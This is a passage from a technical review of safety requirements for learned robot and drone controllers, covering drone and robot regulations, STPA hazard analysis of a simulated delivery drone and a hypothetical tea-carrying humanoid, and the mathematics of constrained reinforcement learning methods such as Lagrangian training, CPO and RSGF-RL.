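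| Requirement | Number | Machine | Legal force | Addresses learned control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107, Category 1 | At most 0.55 lb (250 g) | Drones over people | Binding | No |
| US Part 107, Category 2 | Injury below that from 11 foot-pounds (15 J) | Drones over people | Binding | No |
| US Part 107, Category 3 | Injury below that from 25 foot-pounds (34 J) | Drones over people, restricted sites or no hovering | Binding | No |
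| US Part 108 | Right of way with four exceptions | Drones beyond the pilot's sight | Proposed; under review on 3 December 2026 | Not in the right-of-way provisions |
| EU open category | Under 25 kg; at most 120 m high | Drones outdoors | Binding | No, but a pilot must be able to intervene |
| EU class C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J to the head; at most 19 m/s | Drones outdoors | Binding | No |
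| SORA | One death on the ground per million flight hours | Drones that need authorisation | Accepted way to comply | No |
| EASA machine-learning guidance | None | Aircraft, including drones | Guidance | Yes, but not reinforcement learning |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Speeds and forces from the maker's risk assessment | Home robots | Voluntary; replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 | Covers wrong autonomous decisions |
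| ISO 10218:2025 | 65 N on the face, 140 N on the chest when trapped | Factory robots | Voluntary | No |
| ISO 13849-1, level d | Under one dangerous failure per million hours | Protective functions of any machine | Voluntary | No |
| ISO 13850 | Stop category 0 or 1 | Machines with an emergency stop | Voluntary | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Not yet settled | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Draft; due about May 2028 | Not in its stated scope |
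| EU Machinery Regulation | Stay within the defined task and space; keep safety-decision data for one year | Machinery; home humanoids arguably included | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Yes, as "self-evolving behaviour" |

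## Working out the requirements for a particular machine by hazard analysis

Under ISO 13482, makers of home robots set their own limits on speed and force through a risk assessment. Drone rules are more specific, but they don't set a minimum distance between a particular drone and a tree. Before any constrained training, engineers have to work out such requirements through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a machine could cause harm.

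In many older methods, analysts consider what happens if each part of a machine breaks. These methods are a poor fit for learned policies, which can cause an accident while every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, instead treats accidents as failures of control.

### The steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains the method using an aircraft's wheel brakes. Analysts first list losses, meaning anything the people involved find unacceptable to lose, such as a life, an aircraft or a mission. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground is a hazard. Brake failure is a possible cause of that hazard rather than a hazard itself, and a strong wind does not count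 as a hazard because designers cannot control the weather.

Analysts restate each hazard as a system-level constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent it. If the hazard is that the aircraft gets too close to other objects, the constraint is that it must keep a minimum distance from them. Analysts also write constraints for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, for example that the aircraft must detect the breach and avoid a collision.

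Next, analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The flight crew sets the automatic brake controller, the controller commands the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels. A command in this diagram is an unsafe control action if it leads to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four ways this can happen:

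- The command is missing when the system needs it. For example, the controller does not brake after landing.
- The controller gives the command in the wrong situation, or with the wrong strength or direction. For example, it brakes during take-off.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command ends too soon or lasts too long. For example, the controller releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

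Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. But analysts still have to think of the situations in which each command would be unsafe, and they can easily miss some.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. For example, an aircraft's wheels may skate over the water on a wet runway and turn too slowly for the sensors to register a landing. The controller then treats the aircraft as still airborne and does not brake, although no part has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal, and the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air. Analysts also look for scenarios in which the command is right but the machine does not carry it out.

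STPA considers the worst case, so analysts list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard would usually catch it. STPA does not specify how often a breach is tolerable, so an engineer who wants to turn an STPA constraint into a chance constraint has to get the probability from elsewhere, such as the performance levels in ISO 13849-1.

### A delivery drone in a simulated forest

Analysts can examine the commands that pass between the planning and steering modules of a conventional autopilot, but a policy that maps sensor readings straight to actions has no such internal commands. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore replaced the control structure with the phases of the mission. They test the trained policy in each phase and look for unsafe control actions in the recorded flights.

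They tried this on a simulated quadcopter, modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, that delivers packages in a forest. The drone may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must deliver the package within half a metre of its target. The losses are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. The researchers identified three hazards:

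- The drone comes closer than the minimum separation to an obstacle or another aircraft.
- The drone fails to reach its destination.
- The drone fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

The analysis has two system-level constraints. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it gets closer, it must detect this and act to prevent a collision. Neither constraint sets a separate distance for people, although injury is the first loss listed. A drone that treated a hiker as an obstacle could pass 0.25 metres from the hiker's face, whereas European rules require a C2 drone to stay at least 5 metres from bystanders even in low-speed mode.

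The mission has three phases: take-off and flight to the forest, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The researchers trained one policy for the whole mission, using PPO for 20 million steps, but they report results only for obstacle avoidance. In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a target on the other side. They ran 20 flights per condition. With a single tree as the obstacle, success fell sharply as the wind rose:

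| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| Still air | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Failures in the strongest wind are unsurprising because it was faster than the drone's speed limit, but at 9 metres per second it was only a fresh breeze. The policy's success rate also fell when the researchers replaced the single tree with a cluster of three, to 90% even in still air.

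The table omits the most important result, which is that the drone broke the 0.25-metre rule when flying past a single tree in still air, even though all 20 flights counted as successes. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that the breaches did not lead to a loss, but do not report how many flights had breaches or how close the drone came. In STPA, coming too close is itself the hazard, whether or not the drone hits anything. Engineers therefore need to count breaches as well, because a success rate based on reaching the target cannot show whether a policy satisfies a separation constraint.

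Twenty flights are also too few to show that failures are rare. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, 20 flights without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. In winds of 4.5 metres per second, where one flight failed, the limit is about 22%. Senczyszyn and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. Their results do not support this conclusion, because the drone broke its safety constraint even in still air.

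The researchers attribute most failures to one unsafe control action, in which the drone does not steer away strongly enough. In the 9-metre-per-second wind, it sometimes steered too strongly. These descriptions don't explain why the drone moved as it did. The researchers acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of what causes the network's decisions.

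To score how well the drone avoided obstacles, they used a penalty that grows as the distance $d$ falls below 0.25 metres:

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{0.25-d}{0.25}$$

At 12.5 centimetres the penalty is −2.5, and at zero distance it is −5. A constraint-based method could treat the same quantity, with its sign reversed, as a cost and limit it separately. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead made the penalty for coming too close part of the reward, where a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. They also added training stages with stronger wind, each lasting 3 million steps. They left the results of this retraining for future work, citing a lack of space. The study therefore shows that its hazard analysis method can find faults in a policy, but not that the proposed fixes work.

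The researchers also mention that experts have to divide the mission into phases by hand, that thorough testing takes a lot of computing power, and that rare failures may still escape it. The analysis also assumes that the simulation is accurate. They recommend testing with noisy sensors, blocked views, slow motors, fog and moving obstacles, but report results only for wind and different arrangements of trees.

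### Asking developers for evidence

Once a team has its requirements, someone has to check whether the design meets them. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for this called SAFE-RL. Its three goals are readiness for real-world conditions, management of risk, and human oversight and control. These are divided into ten subgoals with 17 questions. Developers have to support each answer with evidence, by choosing from listed options or writing their own justification. The researchers prefer questions to a traditional safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, because writing such an argument can reinforce its author's existing beliefs.

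Three people tried the questionnaire on their own projects. Two were co-authors who work on drones, and the third was an outside expert who works on small ground vehicles. The paper prints their answers to two of the questions.

One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike those it was trained on. The co-author working on obstacle avoidance answered yes and described measuring how far each new observation lies from the training data. The co-author working on battery use and routes said, "I don't have a complete answer for this", and assumed that the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection, but the paper still puts a tick next to this answer.

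The other question is whether a human overseer can see the factors that matter most for safety. Both drone developers answered yes, but they described displays that the overseer "will" have. The ground-vehicle expert said the question did not apply, because only the people training the deployed vehicles oversee them.

Dearstyne and colleagues candidly published these answers, but none of them contains a test result. SAFE-RL is useful for finding missing safeguards. To judge existing safeguards, developers would also need to attach measurements, such as how many dangerous situations the anomaly detector caught. Such a detector flags unfamiliar situations, so it might not have helped the forest drone, which broke its separation rule in still air, under conditions close to those in its training.

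### An illustration: a robot carrying tea past a toddler

The same steps work for a home robot. Suppose a humanoid carries an open mug of hot tea from the kitchen to the sofa while a toddler plays nearby. The numbers in this example are assumptions rather than measurements of a real product.

According to *Comparison of accidental pediatric scald burns in a tertiary care center*, spill burns usually happen when a child gets in the way of an adult carrying hot liquid or plays with a container of it. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* cites findings that water at 60°C can cause a second-degree burn in an adult after three seconds, and in less time in a child.

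Humanoids can already carry liquids. In *Hold My Beer* (2025), a robot with a learned policy walks with an almost full cup. In *SteadyTray*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 to carry objects on a tray, including a filled wine glass. In simulation, their best policy succeeded in 97% of trials when the robot followed walking commands, but in 75% when something pushed the object. A toddler grabbing the mug would be a push of this kind.

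The losses in the tea example are an injury, damage to the home and an undelivered drink. An analyst might list four hazards:

- Hot tea leaves the mug while a person is close enough to be scalded.
- The robot touches a person with too much force.
- The robot loses its balance while someone is close enough for it to fall on them.
- The robot leaves the hot mug where a child can reach it.

The last hazard is easy to miss if the analysis stops when the robot delivers the tea. *Burns in Early Childhood* lists children pulling containers towards themselves as a common cause of scalds. In STPA, the toddler running into the room is one of the worst-case conditions that the robot has to handle, not a hazard, because the maker cannot control it.

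The analyst then goes through the robot's movement commands:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The robot does not step back when the toddler reaches for the mug |
| Given in the wrong situation | The robot walks forward with the toddler in its path |
| Too late | The robot starts to slow down only when the toddler is within reach |
| Ends too soon | The robot stops so abruptly that tea spills over the rim |

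The last row reveals a conflict, since a hard stop prevents a collision but may spill the tea. Suppose that the robot slows down at a steady rate $a$. The surface of the tea tilts, and its front edge rises by

$$h = \frac{r\,a}{g}$$

where $r$ is the inner radius of the mug and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In a mug with a radius of 4 centimetres, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, the tea reaches the rim when $a$ is about 2.5 metres per second squared. If braking starts suddenly, sloshing can roughly double the rise, so a sensible limit is about 1.2.

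A robot walking at 0.8 metres per second then takes 0.67 seconds and 0.27 metres to stop. If the toddler approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed in ISO 13855, they cover another 1.07 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start braking when the toddler is at least 1.3 metres away, before allowing for the time it takes to detect the toddler or finish a step. The required distance depends on how full the mug is, so a general standard could hardly specify it.

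Loss scenarios describe how the robot might break this rule. Its cameras may miss a toddler crouching behind the sofa, or it may have wrongly recorded that the mug holds cold water. It may also brake correctly but slip on a wet floor.

A lid would prevent many of these spills without any training, but assuming that cups have lids can make analysts overlook the hazard. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) studies a robot waiter that might work in restaurants or at home. It assumes that cups will have lids and that hot drinks will need no special handling. These simplifications are reasonable for a research project, but a maker that kept them would have excluded scalds before the analysis began.

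In six sessions in 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues applied prompts such as "omission" and "late" to the steps of the waiter's task. The prompts helped them find faults inside the robot, but not identify the people and objects it might encounter. These matter because a fast robot does little damage if it hits a chair but can seriously harm a child. The researchers concluded that most of what a robot has to handle may lie outside its assigned task, and they designed a second analysis of the robot's surroundings, including floors, objects, animals and people. Four people tried it for less than two hours and identified numerous safety requirements, though they needed the researchers' help to complete the form.

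No hazard analysis method guarantees a complete list. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this point about STPA, as do Senczyszyn and colleagues about their own version. Hazard analysis also takes time. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met regularly from February to August 2023 to do two STPA analyses of reinforcement learning for insulin dosing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that STPA is too slow for rapid development and that developers often lack the expertise. A company that updates its robot every month would struggle to repeat a six-month analysis for each version.

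### Which requirements can become costs

To use these requirements in constrained training, engineers have to turn them into costs. This is easy for some and hard for others:

| Requirement | Possible cost | What the machine has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays 0.25 m from obstacles | 1 for each step closer than that | Distance |
| The robot brakes gently with an open mug | 1 for each step above 1.2 m/s² | Acceleration |
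| The mug stays upright | 1 for each step beyond a set tilt | Angle of the mug |
| The robot does not press too hard on a person | 1 for each step above the force limit | Contact force |
| The robot starts braking 1.3 m from a toddler when carrying hot tea | 1 for each step closer than that without braking | Distance and speed, whether the person is a toddler, whether the tea is hot |
| The robot does not leave hot tea within a child's reach | 1 for each unsafe placement | Height and temperature of the mug, whether a child may come by later |

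The first four requirements involve distance, acceleration, angle and force, which a machine can measure or estimate with suitable sensors. Huang and colleagues used similar quantities in *SteadyTray*, but as rewards rather than costs. They rewarded the robot for keeping the object upright and in contact with the tray. Neither quantity measures spills directly, because tea can slosh out of an upright mug.

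The requirements involving toddlers and hot tea are harder because the robot has to recognise both. Engineers can write these requirements as costs in simulation, where toddlers and hot mugs are already labelled, but relying on those labels can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a policy always brakes for a toddler in simulation, so its cost is zero, but the real robot's cameras fail to recognise the toddler in one encounter out of 1,000. With ten encounters a day, the robot will fail to brake about once every 100 days.

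Engineers can measure this problem by testing the same safety mechanism with perfect and imperfect information. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes such a test on simulated robot arms that have to avoid objects named in an instruction. One version of the safety filter receives the objects' exact positions from the simulator, while the other uses only camera images, the instruction and the arm's joint readings. The difference in their violation rates shows how much less safe the arm is when the filter relies on perception. The tea robot needs the same comparison, but its task is harder because an ordinary camera cannot measure the temperature of tea.

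A robot that recognises everything around it still has to determine which rules apply. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) gives the example of moving a container of liquid near electronics, where a limit on distance alone does not fully account for the danger. The same movement with an empty cup would be harmless.

One option is to let people state the rules. *From Words to Safety* (2025) presents a system that converts instructions in ordinary language into predefined types of constraint, locates the relevant objects and enforces the constraints with a safety filter. A parent could tell the robot to stay away from the baby, but this only helps if the parent thinks of the danger and the system identifies the baby correctly.

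A simpler solution is to treat every person as a toddler and every drink as scalding. The robot then only has to detect people and cups, and the braking rule becomes a limit on distance and speed. The robot would be slower and would often stop for adults who are in no danger, but that is acceptable for the first home robots. A temperature sensor in the hand could later let it move faster with cold drinks, but it should keep the distance required for toddlers from everyone until it can reliably tell adults from toddlers.

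## Mathematical guarantees for limits on average cost

Engineers can express a safety requirement as a cost, such as 1 for every step a drone spends within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They can then subtract the cost from the reward as a penalty or limit it separately. Most of the mathematical results proved about these two approaches concern the average cost per episode, whereas requirements from a hazard analysis usually apply at every moment.

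### The case for keeping safety out of the reward

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues for separate limits instead of penalties, mainly because nobody can calculate in advance which penalty will produce a required level of safety. The machine learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A drone, for example, might avoid collisions by never taking off. A cost limit specifies the requirement directly, including when the machine is safe enough. With a penalty, the machine keeps giving up reward to lower the cost even after further reductions stop making a useful difference.

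They also objected that a fixed penalty does not keep a machine safe while it is learning. They expected robots to start training in the real world, because people are hard to simulate. But the drones and humanoids described so far learned almost entirely in simulation, so the difficulty of choosing a penalty matters more for them.

Suppose a drone can cross a living room by two routes. The short route earns 10 points but passes close to a lamp and has 2 unsafe steps on average. The long route earns 6 points and has no unsafe steps. With a penalty of $w$ points per unsafe step, the short route earns $10 - 2w$ points on average. Training therefore favours the short route if $w$ is below 2 and the long route if $w$ is above 2.

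A defender of penalties can reply that any $w$ above 2 makes this drone perfectly safe. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) supports this reply by showing that, under conditions discussed below, varying the penalty produces the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost as varying the cost limit. In practice, the squatting G1 was about as safe with a well-chosen penalty as with a constrained method.

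However, the right penalty depends on everything else in the reward. Suppose the maker later wants faster deliveries and raises the reward for the short route to 14 points. With a penalty of 2.1, which used to be enough, the short route is now worth 9.8 points, and the drone goes back to flying past the lamp. A cost limit would not have to change, which is the best reason to prefer limits for a product that its maker updates often. Engineers would still have to test the result of each change to the task.

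Engineers can specify a cost incorrectly even when it is separate from the reward. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost function. They reply that engineers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot's task is. Engineers can therefore reuse a good cost across tasks. But the forest drone's 0.25-metre rule would have been just as inadequate for hikers if its designers had written it as a constraint. A separate cost is at least easier to review than a safety term in the reward. Mestres and colleagues used 19 reward terms to teach the G1 to walk, and a reviewer would struggle to predict how a twentieth term for safety would interact with them.

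### How the Lagrangian method sets the penalty

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts it automatically during training. Its central quantity is the multiplier $\lambda$, the price in reward points of one unit of cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the cost limit, the method works with

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

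Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes the multiplier to lower it. In practice, this means repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost, $\hat J_c$.
2. Update the price with a step size $\eta$, without letting it fall below zero:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

3. Improve the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

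The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. Engineers no longer have to guess the weight, but they must still choose $\eta$.

In the living-room example, the limit is 1 unsafe step, $\eta = 0.3$, and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0. The drone first takes the short route, which has 2 unsafe steps. This exceeds the limit by 1, so the multiplier rises by 0.3 at each update. After seven updates it reaches 2.1, and the drone switches to the long route, which has no unsafe steps. This is 1 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to 1.8 and the drone switches back. From then on it alternates between the two routes.

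The average cost over these updates is exactly 1, as required. But the best policy that meets the limit would choose each route with probability 1/2 and earn 8 points on average, and neither of these policies does that. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets a drone that either breaks the limit or is more cautious than it has to be.

PPO changes a policy only slightly at each update, so real training is less abrupt, but the problem is general. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. The robot can do this perfectly by choosing at random between its two available moves, but no fixed weights can ensure that training finds this policy. If one of the two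 required regions has a higher weight, the robot has no reason to visit the other, and if their weights are equal, visiting only one scores as well as visiting both.

They solve this by treating the multiplier as one of the policy's inputs and continuing to update it after training, while the robot is in use. They prove that the robot's long-run average costs then meet their limits with probability one, and that its expected reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step can be from the limit. The proof assumes that the policy is optimal for every value of the multiplier, which a neural network can only approximate.

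This method suits a limit on something like energy use. It works less well as a safety measure, because the penalty falls whenever the robot has been safer than required. The living-room drone would take the long route until the penalty had fallen far enough, then fly past the lamp. If the lamp were a person, the maker would do better to keep the cautious policy and accept 6 points instead of 8.

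### What the zero-duality-gap result assumes

The Lagrangian method replaces the original problem, finding the best policy within the limit, with a search for the best nonnegative multiplier, and the two problems can have different optimal values. For any such multiplier, the highest achievable $L$ is at least as high as the reward of the best policy within the limit, because the second term doesn't lower $L$ for a policy that meets the limit. The lowest of these values over all nonnegative multipliers is therefore an upper bound on that reward, and the difference between the two is the duality gap.

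In the example, the highest achievable $L$ for a given $\lambda$ is $\max(10 - 2\lambda, 6) + \lambda$. Its minimum is 8, at $\lambda = 2$. The coin-tossing policy also earns 8, so the gap is zero. If the drone had to commit to one route, it could earn at most 6 within the limit, and the gap would be 2.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general. Their proof describes a policy by the share of time the machine spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Mixing the shares of any two policies in any proportion gives the shares of some third policy, whose reward and cost are mixed in the same proportion. The problem is therefore linear in these shares, although it is nonconvex in the network's weights.

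The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, which is easy to arrange, and that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. It therefore does not cover a limit of zero unsafe steps, the strictest an engineer could set, because no policy can have fewer than zero.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can be any function. Paternain and colleagues show that the result holds approximately for neural networks that can imitate any policy closely enough. If the network's action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the ideal ones in every state, the total difference in how the machine spends its discounted time is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 0.1, which would still allow the machine to spend 5 percentage points more of its discounted time in unsafe states. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the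 best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier, and PPO may find a worse one.

The duality gap can be above zero when the physics is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a gap above zero, in which the policy has to perform well under the worst transition probabilities within a range. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. Engineers face this kind of problem when they require a humanoid to meet its limit on every floor between dry carpet and wet tile, rather than on average over those floors.

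### Constrained Policy Optimization

A policy trained with the Lagrangian method can exceed its cost limit while the penalty on cost is too low. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy during training close to meeting the limit. CPO checks the predicted cost of each new policy before adopting it.

The difficulty is that the data come from the old policy $\pi_k$. CPO uses them to estimate the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which is how much more cost than usual follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then predicts the new policy's total cost and requires

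$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d$$

This prediction combines the new policy's actions with the states that the old policy visited. If the new policy makes a drone fly closer to a wall, the drone will encounter states near the wall more often than the data suggest. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains in restating the method, the prediction and its slope are exact when the two policies are identical. The prediction becomes less reliable as the policies move apart. CPO therefore also keeps the new policy inside a trust region, where the average difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most a small number $\tau$.

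Among the policies that satisfy both conditions, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Achiam and colleagues proved that its true cost cannot exceed

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\tau}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

Mestres and colleagues ran CPO for comparison with a discount factor of 0.99 and $\tau = 0.01$. With these settings, the last term of the bound is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If every unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never be more than 100, so the bound allows any possible total once $\epsilon_c$ exceeds 0.07. Limiting the possible excess to 1 when $\epsilon_c$ is 0.1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. Engineers also cannot measure $\epsilon_c$ by sampling, because it is a maximum over all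 states and the worst state may never appear in the data.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit if the first policy meets it. It adds a safety margin that grows with the difference between the old and new policies. They did not use this version because the margin is so large when $\gamma$ is close to 1 that training would barely progress. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) reports the same problem with a related algorithm and replaces the strict version with a trust region. Because estimation errors can still produce a bad update, that algorithm shortens each proposed step until the constraints appear to hold, but this check also relies on estimates. In Ray and colleagues' benchmark, approximation errors appeared to prevent CPO from fully meeting its limits in nearly every task.

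### Robust safe gradient flow

In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended a newer method, robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning (RSGF-RL). It also aims to keep every policy within the limit during training, but it comes with a calculation of how many simulated runs this takes and how likely the method is to fail.

Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $V(\theta)$ the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so that $V \le 0$ means the policy meets it. Let $g$ be the change in the weights that ordinary training would make to raise the reward. RSGF-RL looks for the change $\xi$ closest to $g$ that satisfies

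$$\alpha V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0$$

and then updates the weights to $\theta + h\,\xi$, where $h$ is a step size. The middle term predicts how much the change will raise the cost. The last term is a reserve for errors in that prediction, which grow with the size of the change. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses.

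The effect is easiest to see with a single weight. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both be 1, and let the cost rise by 1 for each unit increase in the weight:

| Policy's position | $V$ | Allowed change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | −0.2 | Up to +0.18 |
| Exactly at the limit | 0 | None upwards |
| Above the limit | +0.2 | Down by at least 0.23 |

If a policy's average cost is below the limit, an update may use part of the remaining margin, but if the cost is above the limit, the update must reduce it. If $g$ already satisfies the condition, RSGF-RL leaves it unchanged. The method therefore filters changes to the policy during training but, unlike a safety filter, does not check the machine's actions during use.

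If the algorithm knew $V$ and its gradient exactly and the steps were small enough, each update would guarantee

$$V(\theta_{t+1}) \le (1-\alpha h)\,V(\theta_t)$$

A policy that starts within the limit would stay within it, and any initial excess would shrink by at least a fixed proportion with each update. With $\alpha h = 0.1$, the excess would fall to about a third of its initial size after ten updates.

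Real training has to estimate both quantities from $N$ rollouts, which are simulated runs of the current policy. Mestres and colleagues prove that, over $K$ updates, a policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than a margin $\bar c$, with probability at least $1 - Kq$. This requires

$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{2B^2\ln(4/q)}{\epsilon^2},\ \ \frac{2mG^2\ln(4m/q)}{\epsilon^2}\right\}$$

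Here $\epsilon$ is the sampling error that the engineer will tolerate, $q$ is the accepted chance of a larger error at any one update, and $m$ is the number of weights in the network. $B$ bounds the cost estimate from a single rollout, and $G$ bounds each component of its gradient. The margin is

$$\bar c = \zeta + \epsilon + \frac{(\sqrt{m}\,\zeta' + \epsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - L h)}$$

where $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$ are the systematic errors, or biases, in the estimates of the cost and its gradient, $L$ bounds how fast that gradient can change, and $h$ here is the largest step size. More rollouts reduce $\epsilon$ but leave the biases as they are. Engineers who know $\bar c$ can make the limit stricter by that amount, and the policy will then meet the original limit with the stated probability.

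The theorem is more useful than CPO's bound because it specifies what engineers would have to do to get a guarantee. Covering more updates requires relatively few extra rollouts, because the number of rollouts depends on $q$ only through a logarithm. For 95% confidence over 6,000 updates instead of one, $q$ has to fall from 0.05 to about 0.000008, which only triples the rollouts needed for the cost estimate, whereas halving the error quadruples them.

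### Why an average is not a probability

Ray and colleagues set their limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Very different policies can meet this limit, as in the earlier example of two drones with the same average cost. One policy could take 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while another could be unsafe throughout 2.5% of episodes and safe in the rest.

An average limit restricts the violation rate only if the limit is below 1 unsafe step per episode. The limit of 25 does cap the total time a machine spends in unsafe states at 2.5%, or 90 seconds in every hour. That might be tolerable if "unsafe" means that a drone is flying slightly too close to a bookcase, but not if it means that a robot is pressing too hard on someone's hand.

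### A cost that implies a chance constraint

Engineers can build a sufficiently strict average limit into the cost itself. Suppose that an episode has $n$ steps and must be entirely safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $U_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and charge

$$c_t = U_t - \frac{\delta}{n}$$

Each safe step then earns a small credit of $\delta/n$, and each unsafe step costs slightly less than 1. The limit on the expected total is zero. The proof takes two lines:

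$$0 \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_t\Big] - \delta$$

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_t\Big] \ \le\ \delta$$

The first line restates the limit. The second line holds because each episode that contains an unsafe step adds at least one to the total, so the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at least the share of episodes that contain one.

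With 500 steps and $\delta = 0.1$, each safe step gives a credit of 0.0002, so one unsafe step cancels the credit from ten entirely safe episodes. This kind of limit on average cost can therefore serve as a chance constraint, and any algorithm for average costs can train with it. Because the total can be negative, this limit also avoids the problem that a limit of zero causes for the duality theorem.

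Mestres and colleagues trained with a smoothed version of this cost, in which the credit shrinks as the machine approaches the edge of the safe region. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original one, so the proof still holds. But they also discounted later steps, which made training work better in practice and weakens the guarantee to

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{n\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{n-1}}$$

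Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1. For the humanoid policies, with 500 steps per episode, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 30. The theorem then guarantees only that the probability of an unsafe episode is below 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For the drone, with 1,000 steps per episode, $\kappa$ is about 2,300. Discounting makes the guarantee uninformative because a fall near the end of an episode adds almost nothing to the discounted cost.

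Mestres and colleagues' remedy is to divide the credit for safe steps by $\kappa$. The guarantee then holds in full, but the limit becomes 30 times stricter for the humanoids and 2,300 times stricter for the drone. They describe their probabilistic guarantees as loose compared with the safety their robots achieved. The experiments may well have produced safe policies, but the theorem does not prove that those policies are safe.

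### From a cost limit to failures per hour

If the machine's use consists of episodes like those in training, engineers can convert an hourly target, such as a performance level or a SORA rate, into a chance constraint:

$$\delta = \text{failures allowed per hour} \times \frac{\text{episode length in seconds}}{3600}$$

Level d and the strictest SORA operations require a target of one failure per million hours. With 10-second episodes, this target allows a $\delta$ of about 2.8 in a billion.

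Two calculations show how much simulation a given $\delta$ requires. RSGF-RL's bound, with $B = 1$ and $q = 0.05$, gives the number of rollouts per update needed to estimate the cost to within $\delta$. The rule of three gives the number of failure-free test episodes a finished policy would need for 95% confidence.

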